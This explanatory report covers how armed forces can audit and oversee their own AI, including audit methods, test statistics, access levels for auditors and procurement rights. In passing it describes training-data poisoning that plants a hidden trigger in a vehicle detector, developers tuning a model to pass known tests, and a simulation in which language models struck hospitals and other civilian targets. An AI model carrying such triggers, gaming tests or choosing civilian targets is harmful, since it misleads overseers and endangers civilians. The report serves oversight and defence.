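# How armed forces can oversee their own AI through audit, disclosure and work with civil society

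## What does it mean for armed forces to oversee their own AI?

Oversight of military AI means finding out what an armed force's AI systems do, judging whether they operate lawfully and well enough, and holding someone accountable when they do not. Parliaments, courts, national auditors and journalists do part of this work. The armed forces do much of the rest themselves, since they hold the systems, data and operating records.

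The US military has a lot of AI to oversee. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, says the Department of Defense defines AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. It also reports that department officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, meaning specific scenarios in which people use AI. The department's best-known AI project, Maven, began in 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video. Palantir's Maven Smart System, now the main platform under that name, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, credits it with helping US forces strike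 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day, in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

### Kinds of military AI

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the systems called "military AI" differ so much that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of oversight, since what an examiner should look at depends on what the system does.

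Office and support tools are the least dramatic kind of military AI. Everyday American uses include predictive maintenance and matching personnel to jobs by skill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a briefing on the size and make-up of the US armed forces. GAMECHANGER, a search tool, helps Pentagon staff find the department's own policies. The failures of such tools are mundane but still matter. A language model that summarises a regulation may replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym, leading someone to act on the wrong rule. Software that predicts aircraft faults may never be trained on the worst ones, because the data is often destroyed with the aircraft. An examiner can catch both problems by checking summaries against the original regulations and fault predictions against crash records.

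Intelligence analysis tools sort more imagery, intercepted speech and text than analysts could. Wood and colleagues contrast two products. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, raises the familiar worry about false matches and ethnic bias. Primer's software, which transcribes, translates and summarises Russian radio traffic, could instead flag a harmless local expression as suspect. One overall accuracy figure would hide either problem, so an examiner needs to know the error rates for each group or dialect and where the training data came from.

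Decision-support systems give people information, rankings or recommendations to help them decide. Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces use, is the most discussed example, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. By those accounts, it uses phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address to give each person a risk score, and those with the highest scores are put forward for possible lethal action. Israel says that a human must approve every strike. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), so an examiner has to study the people as well as the software, including how often they reject recommendations and how long they spend on each one. Witnesses also told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control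 of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The time available for checking is also shrinking. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, described a tool that uses software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Target recognition is a narrower task, in which software decides whether a shape in sensor data is, say, a tank. The software can run on an analyst's screen or inside the weapon. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, although they acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames carefully. An examiner wants to know how closely those frames match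 the places, weather and vehicles that the missile will encounter.

Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human input at the time. Some Ukrainian drones do so only in the last stretch of flight, if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The German company Helsing has tested broader autonomy, letting its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. When no one approves each strike, there is no approval to inspect, so oversight has to come before the strike, through testing and limits on area, time and type of target, and afterwards, through recorded data. For drone swarms, even the review afterwards may fail if nobody can reconstruct why the group moved as it did.

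General language models pose a different problem because they have no fixed task. A test on one task is only limited evidence of how a model will perform on another, so an examiner must first find out what staff actually use it for. The German armed forces use iFinder, a document search tool with a chatbot. Its maker says the chatbot cannot fabricate answers because it works from validated internal data. Wood and colleagues think this is almost certainly false. They also cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data compromised a model.

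In practice, one system can combine these kinds. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the department's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems. Anyone examining Maven has to first separate its uses, or risk applying an office tool's standard to a targeting function.

### Audit, review, assurance and testing

People in this field often treat four terms as interchangeable. Suppose an army has a model that marks vehicles in drone video.

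*Test and evaluation* means measuring how well the model performs in controlled or realistic conditions and judging whether that is good enough for its purpose. For example, testers might count how many trucks it misses at dusk.

*Assurance* is evidence arranged into an argument about how much confidence the model deserves. The evidence includes test results and information about the training data and how operators were taught. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says assurance should give an authority enough confidence to approve use in a particular setting. A system that passes tests in the desert, for example, may do badly in snow.

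A *review* is any formal check that ends in a decision, such as approval to field the model. The people responsible for the model may carry out the review themselves. One type is the weapons review, or Article 36 review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

An *audit* is a documented examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by people who did not build or run it. Auditors could examine the drone model without switching it on, by checking whether the dusk tests took place, whether the approving officer saw the results, and whether anyone repeated the tests after the last software update.

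The last definition requires auditors to have some distance from the project but does not specify how much. A team from elsewhere in the same army can carry out an audit, so "self-audit" is not a contradiction, though a sceptical outsider may want more distance. Internal oversight happens inside the defence organisation, while external oversight is carried out by a body outside the chain of command with a mandate to examine the armed forces, such as a parliamentary committee or a national audit office.

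The American system has examples of both internal and external oversight. The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) examined how the department's central AI office governs and buys AI in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…*. The inspectors belong to the department but not to the office they examined. They list their recommendations as "resolved" once management agrees or proposes a remedy, and as "closed" once they have verified the agreed action. GAO has examined the same office from outside the department and reports to Congress. Other bodies don't fit clearly into either category. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which sits within the executive branch but is independent of the agencies and can see classified material.

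### DCAF's three tasks

DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, has advised states since 2000 on the democratic control of their armed forces, police and intelligence services. In 2025 it published a short introduction, DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, in which Alexandru Lazar and Dawn Lui set out in a table how each actor in a defence sector could strengthen oversight of AI. They give armed forces three tasks:

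- set up audit and review processes specific to AI, covering development, deployment and performance;
- disclose whatever is unclassified about their systems' data sources, algorithms and ways of reaching decisions, to stakeholders who include the forces' own personnel and outside overseers;
- work with civil society organisations, universities, research organisations and industry to exchange good practice and lessons.

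This division of labour is useful but very thin. DCAF publishes the paper in a series that introduces topics without promoting particular policies, which may be why Lazar and Lui leave out the methods. They do not say what an auditor should examine, how often, or which systems come first, so the same sentence covers a maintenance tool and a system like Lavender. They give nobody in the table the right to demand a log file or halt a deployment, and they set out no sanctions for an armed force that skips the audit, or reads it and carries on as before. National and international law fill some of these gaps, but unevenly.

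Lazar and Lui recommend independent review panels for police and intelligence services, and they give independent monitoring and auditing to civil society, but they do not use the word "independent" in their entry on audit by armed forces. The disclosure task is also weak because it covers only unclassified information, and defence organisations do much of the classifying. An armed force could meet the task in full and still withhold whatever it had decided to mark as secret. The public may count among the "stakeholders", but Lazar and Lui do not name it in that entry.

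### The double black box

The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security, that national security decisions already happen inside one black box, because classification hides them, Congress lacks staff and expertise, and courts mostly defer to the executive. Many AI systems are a second black box, since users and even programmers generally cannot see why a system recommended what it did. When officials use these systems to make national security decisions, outsiders have a harder time checking the decisions, and the officials themselves no longer fully understand how they were reached.

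Deeks examines each overseer in turn in her 2025 book, in a passage published online as the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. Government lawyers normally ask policymakers what they relied on and why, but they cannot question an algorithm that way. They will also struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train it, so they may not know whether that data was collected unlawfully. Some of their influence passes to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system favours and may have no legal training. Legislators with access to secret programmes have long had trouble with technically complex ones. According to Patel's review of the book, Deeks also warns that legislators may not know which incidents to investigate, because they cannot tell where AI played a part. Courts rarely hear such cases. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks described Congress and the courts as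 the two main channels of oversight and called both reactive.

Assigning blame is also difficult. Secrecy already makes it hard to learn which agency carried out a drone strike. With AI, responsibility for an error may lie with the developer, the data supplier, the unit that configured the system or the officer who trusted it. Deeks calls the combination "double unaccountability". Officials may not even say who is in charge. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November 2026 to confirm who was running the Maven programme.

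Deeks's two boxes, opacity and secrecy, hinder oversight in different ways. Opacity makes a model's errors hard to explain, but it is much less of an obstacle to noticing that they are frequent, because anyone with access to the model can count its mistakes. Secrecy denies outsiders that access. Insiders have to deal only with opacity, which is the main reason to want them to do some of the overseeing.

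### For and against self-oversight

The first advantage of internal oversight is access. An internal team can hold the clearances, read the logs and rerun a test on the original data. A university often could not do this even with permission. At the conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon official said that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and outside researchers would probably face a similar obstacle.

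Another argument for self-oversight is that officers know the harm a missed vehicle or a late warning can do in an operation, which few outsiders know. But officers may know much less about machine learning. Deeks cites interviews by the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, in which officials at several levels of seniority readily admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

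Speed is probably the strongest argument for internal oversight. GAO's October 2026 report responded to a request in a 2024 Senate report. Between the two, Maven's user base doubled in about eight months, and Stanley says that operational units rework the process to improve it. External auditors on that timetable will often describe a system that has since changed. An internal team could find a fault and have the function switched off the same day, if it has been given the authority.

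But armed forces have a conflict of interest when they oversee their own AI. They have good reason to find errors that lose battles or kill their own troops, but less reason to look for errors that harm foreign civilians or would embarrass the commander who championed the system. Deeks argues that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning people, and that outsiders with other missions help correct these problems.

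In Washington, the conflict arises because one official, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), both leads the adoption of AI across the department and oversees "Responsible AI", the department's name for its principles and procedures for lawful, safe and accountable AI. The CDAO's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 after a presidential order on terminology. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI division was responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment and testing, while also streamlining policy barriers. Those aims can coincide, but they conflict when a test goes badly and a deadline is close.

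The department also writes the audit criteria. Its January 2026 AI strategy shifted the emphasis of Responsible AI to using models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Audits against "Responsible AI" in 2022 and late 2026 could therefore apply different tests under the same name. Patel quotes Deeks's observation that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI.

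The chief AI officers of the national security agencies are all responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it. Patel considers moving oversight to a separate office, but warns that such an office may end up cut off from operations and easy to sideline. The agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices are already separate in this way, and she says they have historically lacked the access and resources to do their work.

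## What does an AI-specific audit examine?

Most of an auditor's work is reading, comparing and re-running other people's tests. Suppose the army in the earlier example, whose model marks vehicles in drone video, wants the model to alert analysts to enemy vehicles. The auditor starts with what the army wants from the model, then examines how the developers built and tested it, and ends with the decision that the evidence has to support. At each step, the auditor needs a particular document or log. If nobody can produce it, the auditor records its absence as a finding in the audit report.

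### Purpose, requirements and data

The scope of the audit comes from a statement of intended use. For a system that spots vehicles from the air, "finds vehicles" is too vague. The army should name the camera, flying height, terrain, weather and light, state who receives an alert and what that person may do with it, and list any uses it has ruled out. Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence's governing directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires AI systems to perform reliably within that domain, according to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

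Purpose also determines how strict the audit should be. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with medical devices. Regulators control a tongue depressor lightly and a deep brain implant heavily because of what each is for, and the same algorithm could carry very different risks depending on whether it looks for cats or tumours. If auditors examined the army's detector as a tool for sorting video, a commander can learn little from their audit about using it to build a strike list.

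A requirements specification turns the purpose into numbers, such as the minimum share of vehicles the detector must find and the maximum number of false alerts per hour. The auditor checks who chose the numbers and why. Failing to detect a tank may lead to the deaths of the army's own soldiers, while a false alert may lead to civilian deaths, and no test can settle how to weigh these risks against each other. Raji and colleagues call this a question about values, which the organisation has to answer openly. GAO, whose 2021 accountability framework for AI sets out detailed audit procedures, recommends tracing each requirement from the mission down to the component that meets it. A traceability matrix is a table that links every requirement to a component and a test, so the auditor can see which requirements nobody has tested.

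To examine the data, the auditor needs a datasheet, which records where the images came from, how the developers collected them and what they recommend using them for. The auditor needs the labelling instructions just as much. If the instructions were to mark every lorry as military, the model will have learned to do the same. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the other steps between raw data and a usable dataset, including cleaning, storage and transfer. Errors or poisoned images can enter at any of them. The paper also points out that relevant military data is hard to find. If nobody has filmed the enemy's newest tank from above, for example, developers may turn to synthetic images. Jordan and Sparrow include this topic in their briefing on US test guidance, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation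 of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025).

GAO's procedures have auditors check the datasheet by sampling the training data and running their own statistics. For the detector, two vehicle experts could relabel 500 images without seeing the original labels, and the auditor could count the disagreements. If the developers used synthetic images, GAO's procedures would also have the auditor ask for the originals and why the developers created substitutes.

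The training record shows which code, settings and version of the data produced the model. A model card summarises how the developers built the model, what they intend it for and how it performs on different groups of cases. Burges Salmon explain that guidance for British defence suppliers adds a system card, which covers the whole system and its surroundings, because a model card alone leaves out many of the risks.

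The most valuable check at this stage is probably for overlap between training and test data. GAO, citing the national audit offices of five European countries, warns that reusing training data in a test inflates the score. This is an easy mistake with drone video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the developers split the frames at random, many test frames will be nearly the same as frames in the training set, so the auditor should look for a split by flight or location instead. The record also ties each test result to one version of the model. Retraining a detector to recognise a new vehicle can change how it handles the old ones, so results from the earlier version may not apply.

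### What the test results prove

The auditor needs the test plan, preferably dated before the results, and the raw output for every image. The plan shows who chose the test cases and whether they included difficult ones, such as tractors and school buses. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* recommends that testers control the data going into the system. GAO wants records full enough for an auditor to reproduce the results, and its procedures include rerunning test cases through the model.

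No test covers everything, and the US Department of Defense acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The auditor therefore examines how well the test sample matches the conditions of use, because an average score can hide a bad mismatch. Suppose the test set contains 900 vehicles in desert and 100 in forest. The detector finds 882 of the desert vehicles (98%) and 68 of the forest ones (68%). Its overall score is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but a brigade heading into a forest would have a detector that misses almost one vehicle in three. To recalculate the score for each condition, the auditor needs every test image labelled with terrain, light, weather, height and vehicle type.

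Now suppose the detector performs equally well everywhere, finding 95% of real targets and wrongly flagging 2% of other objects. How far an analyst can trust an alert still depends on how common targets are. The table shows the detector's results for 10,000 objects in two areas.

| | 10% of objects are targets | 1% of objects are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (95% of targets) | 950 | 95 |
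| Other objects | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (2% of other objects) | 180 | 198 |
| All alerts | 1,130 | 293 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 950 / 1,130 = 84% | 95 / 293 = 32% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the second area has a tenth as many targets and almost the same number of other objects to mistake for them. The share of alerts that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the share of targets the detector finds, *f* is the share of other objects it wrongly flags and *p* is the share of objects that are targets. If half the objects in a test set were targets, 98% of alerts would be right. To keep that share at 84% where only 1% of objects are targets, the developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.18%.

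The detection rate *s* and the false-flag rate *f* also change between settings. If dusk cuts the detection rate to 80% and raises the false-flag rate to 5%, only about 14% of alerts in the area with few targets are right. The auditor therefore also needs an estimate, from intelligence staff or earlier missions, of how common targets are where the army will fly. The developers may not have this document. Such estimates can be poor, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for a range of values.

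Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. Suppose the army requires that the detector never flags a marked ambulance, and the detector passes 300 trials. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the trials support only a failure rate below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 300 frames from a single pass over one ambulance are closer to one trial than to 300.

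### Attackers, operators and the final decision

The rule of three doesn't help with security, because an enemy picks the worst input rather than a random one. The enemy may paint vehicles in patterns that confuse the detector, build decoys, or slip altered images into the training data. The auditor needs the threat assessment and the log of attacks attempted in testing, which should include what the testers knew about the model and how long they had. If a team found no weaknesses after only one afternoon of testing, that is weak evidence that the system is secure.

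Auditors should test the user interface separately, since analysts act on what they see on a screen. GAO's procedures on human supervision have auditors collect workload assessments, test plans and descriptions of users' experience, and interview people who took part in trials. For the detector, the most useful record is a log of what analysts did with each alert, because testing the model alone cannot show how many false alerts they pass on. Of the 293 alerts in the area with few targets, 95 are correct. If analysts keep all of those and reject 80% of the false ones, they still pass on about 40 false targets, and roughly 70% of what they pass on is right. If automation bias makes them accept nearly every alert, that share falls towards 32%.

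The last step links the evidence to a decision through a document called an assurance case, which breaks the decision into claims and attaches evidence to each. One claim might be that the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles in open desert in daylight. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based approach of this kind for the US Defense Department, with the aim of fielding AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. The auditor checks whether evidence supports each claim and whether the approval goes beyond the claims. The evidence might support using the detector to draw an analyst's attention in the desert, but not using it in forest or to compile a strike list. The force's approval procedures determine what the approving officer must do next.

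### The Raji and GAO methods

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published their method in January 2020. At the time, outsiders carried out most of the prominent audits of algorithms, usually after a product had launched and with access only to its outputs. Their internal audit runs alongside development and can stop a launch. It has five stages:

- In *scoping*, auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow.
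- In *mapping*, they record who built what, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of ways the product could fail and what would follow. Aerospace engineers have long used such lists.
- In *artifact collection*, they check that model cards, datasheets and other records exist. If some are missing, they may require the team to write them or do so themselves.
- In *testing*, they try to provoke the failures on the list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
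- In *reflection*, they compare the results with the promised principles, agree on remedies with the engineers and write a summary report. A design history file keeps the evidence behind it, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

The paper follows an imaginary company through two projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Its training set has too few older faces, and the audit ends with a plan to retrain the model on more varied data. The other is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger. That audit might end with the project being cancelled. Both examples are invented, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence that it catches faults that ordinary testing misses. Raji and colleagues do not settle how to choose which systems to audit. They also concede that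 internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they consider a virtue.

GAO's framework covers more of the organisation and continues after launch. GAO drew it up from a forum of experts, published research and interviews, including with inspectors general. It has 31 key practices in four parts:

| Part | Practices | What it covers | Example for the vehicle detector |
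|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Goals, roles, staff, risk management, legal compliance | Who has the authority to switch it off? |
| Data | 8 | Origin, reliability, bias and security of the data | Do the images include local civilian lorries? |
| Performance | 9 | Tests of each component and of the whole system, human supervision | Does the tracking software count one vehicle twice? |
| Monitoring | 5 | Drift, corrective action, continued usefulness, wider use | How much decline will the army accept before retraining? |

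For each practice, GAO lists questions and tells auditors what to collect, what to review and whom to interview. To check roles and responsibilities, for example, auditors collect organisation charts and policies, assess whether the structure allows timely corrections, and ask managers and other staff whether they understand who is responsible for what. The interviews can reveal written procedures that staff don't follow. GAO also distinguishes between components and systems, which is useful because a good detector can still feed a tracker or map display that introduces errors.

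The framework is still in use. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, presented it to Congress as a guide for the US veterans' department, whose count of AI use cases rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. But the framework contains no pass marks. Many of its questions begin "To what extent", so two competent auditors could gather the same evidence and disagree on whether it is good enough. An armed force that adopts the framework has to set its own thresholds, ideally before it sees any results.

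### Changes for military use

Both methods were developed in civilian settings, and some parts don't suit military use. Raji and colleagues check a product against the principles its maker has declared. That is a weak standard for an army, particularly when a defence ministry can change its definition of Responsible AI. A military audit also needs fixed legal criteria, above all the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians.

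Both methods also rely on hearing from people whom the system may harm. GAO suggests involving affected communities and civil liberties advocates in testing. An army can rarely consult the people who live under its drones about the detector. Investigators of past civilian casualties, regional specialists and humanitarian workers could supply only some of the missing knowledge, such as what a wedding convoy looks like from the air.

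Military settings also vary widely. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) divides them by domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), by five types of operation and by three phases, from peace through a "grey zone" to high-intensity war. That makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts. The paper compares an underwater vehicle, which may have to classify a possible mine in real time from noisy signals, with a satellite that has hours or days to avoid a collision. The satellite's operators can study the software's reasoning before they act. The underwater vehicle needs confidence levels and a safe way to fail, so an auditor would look for evidence of those. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% in each of the 75 contexts would take 22,500 trials without a failure. Few systems need to work in all of them, which is another reason to keep the statement of intended use narrow.

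A military auditor will also find test records from different stages of a system's life. In the United States, developmental testing checks a design while engineers can still change it, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers that stage. In operational testing, the intended users try the system in realistic conditions, while live-fire testing looks at weapons' effects and at how equipment withstands attack. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for both. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that the department should treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life, not as a single event. Auditors can often find problems by comparing stages that they would miss by looking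 at one result alone, such as when a detector scores 95% with its developers but 80% with a tired crew.

### Auditing language models

An auditor can mark a vehicle detector's answer right or wrong, but needs a scoring rule for what counts as an error in a language model's text. For a summary of an intelligence report, the auditor could count the statements the report does not support and the important facts left out. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, and can change its answer when the wording changes slightly, so the auditor has to ask each question many times and in several forms.

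The auditor also needs different records, covering the exact model version, the standing instructions, each user's questions, any documents the model retrieved, its answers and what the user did with them. If the model acts as an agent, the log must also cover every tool it used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls the full chain "decision–action lineage". The chain runs from source data through recommendation and decision to action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. Without this record, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a planner or the software first proposed a target.

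Long exchanges can also bring out behaviour that a single question misses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this in a simulated air conflict with three off-the-shelf models: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In every run, one model played all six fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, and a separate model summarised what had happened. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall carried out 90 runs, ten per model in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

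| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty score, averaged from three historical attacks on similar targets. A bridge scores 5 and a hospital 210. Across the three models, the average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes, but LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than either other model to strike a civilian target at least once.

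If every nation used all its actions, a run would contain 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 of them, and choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. All three models made far fewer, so they were mostly avoiding civilian targets. But the law does not permit even an occasional deliberate strike on a hospital, so the share of runs with any civilian strike is more useful to an auditor. Even if a model made no civilian strikes in 30 runs, an auditor could conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 10% of its runs would include one.

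Drinkall acknowledges that the aggression may partly reflect a menu in which half the options were strikes, that the casualty scores rest on few cases, and that without human players the study can't show whether officers would have done better. The models had no military tuning and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results are poor evidence about any system in service today. The method is more useful, because an armed force could run the same simulation on each model it is considering buying, with its own rules of engagement and a group of its own officers for comparison. Drinkall contrasts the simulation with a test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders and counted refusals. Such a test may miss a model that refuses a plainly illegal order but increasingly chooses civilian targets as a crisis goes on.

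### Levels of access

Drinkall needed access only to the models' outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and compares it with three fuller kinds.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could add for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Error rates by condition, simple tests with decoys |
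| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How sure the model was when it made a mistake |
| White-box | Weights (the numbers a model learns in training), internal signals and the ability to retrain the model | A faster search for camouflage that defeats it, clues to which image features trigger an alert |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, developers' own test results, details of deployment | Labelling errors, overlap between training and test images, tests that went badly |

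An auditor can learn a lot from a system's outputs alone. Everything in the vehicle detector's table of alerts, for instance, comes from counting outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. The auditor can try new inputs instead of relying on the developer's records, and can reuse the same tests after the developer changes the model's design.

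Casper and colleagues object that such results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Hidden triggers are a particular worry for an army. Suppose someone has poisoned the training images so that the detector ignores any vehicle with a small white triangle on its roof. The detector could still pass a test of 10,000 images if none showed the triangle. An auditor with the training data might notice the odd images, and one with the weights would have more ways to search for the trigger, but neither is certain to find it.

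Auditors learn different things from a model's weights and from its training data. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with only full white-box access still cannot evaluate the training data or the developers' methods. For the army's detector, the data is probably more useful than the weights, since the most likely faults are poor labels and unrepresentative images. For a general language model, the weights may be more useful, since the training data is too large to read and retraining the model slightly can expose harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out.

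Talking to developers gives auditors information that none of the files contain. An engineer may remember that the team dropped a test site because the results were embarrassing, or that one contractor's labels were always late and careless. Raji and colleagues also recommend interviews because each choice of dataset or model design can look sensible to the person who made it and cause problems only in combination with other choices.

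The usual objection to deep access is that secrets may leak. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying its weights, along with secure rooms and legal penalties for leaks. Armed forces already handle secrets in similar ways, so a supplier is more likely than a security officer to block their own auditors. GAO advises agencies to require access to data, models and parameters in their contracts.

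Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used. A commander who reads only that a detector "passed" cannot tell whether the auditors searched for a hidden trigger or only counted the vehicles it found.

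## Which reviews come before a system is fielded?

Suppose the army with the vehicle detector wants to put it in an attack drone, which would find a vehicle and strike it without a human choosing the target. Before first use, the drone needs a contract, a legal review, tests and the signature of someone who accepts the remaining risk. Countries arrange these steps differently and often run some of them in parallel. They also differ in how independent the people who check a system are from the people who want it in service.

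### Audit rights in the contract

An auditor's later work depends heavily on the procurement officer, who usually wants the purchase to succeed. If the contract gives the army no access to the supplier's training images, its auditors may never see them. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They want armed forces to write testable requirements before inviting bids, because adding requirements to a finished product is costly.

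For the drone, an auditor would want the contract to cover at least the following.

| Right | What the contract could specify | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Access to training and test images, with records of their origin | Nobody outside the company can look for bad labels or overlap between the two sets |
| Documentation | Model card, test plans and all results, including failures | The army sees only the results that the supplier chooses to show |
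| Test access | Permission to run the army's own tests, including simulated attacks, on the exact version it will use | The army has to rely on the supplier's figures |
| Notice of updates | Warning before each change, a version number and time to retest | The drone in service may run a model that nobody approved |

British rules cover part of this list. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, requires teams to document where all training and test data came from, including data from suppliers. But it says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, and it uses "should" to mean good practice, not an obligation. An auditor could therefore find a complete record of where the data came from but have no right to see the data itself.

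The US government has done little to learn which contract terms work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at the Department of Defense, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as good terms on data rights or testing, because agency policies did not require it. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start. Until they do, if a Pentagon official discovers too late that a contract gives no access to test data, there is no routine way to warn the next buyer.

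Officials also told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor continually supplying the outputs. Notice of updates is especially important here, since a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can replace it without making a new delivery. In other cases, companies offered AI tools before the agency had a specific requirement for them, which leaves an auditor with no agreed standard for judging the product.

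NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. This protects commanders from losing a system mid-operation. It helps less with an update that the vendor considers an improvement, such as one that finds more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks.

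Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. They also want procurement authorities to keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, since a right to test is of little use to an army that has no one able to do it. They found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases apply their Responsible AI commitments.

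### The weapons review

Military lawyers have to decide whether the drone is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a weapons review whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*.

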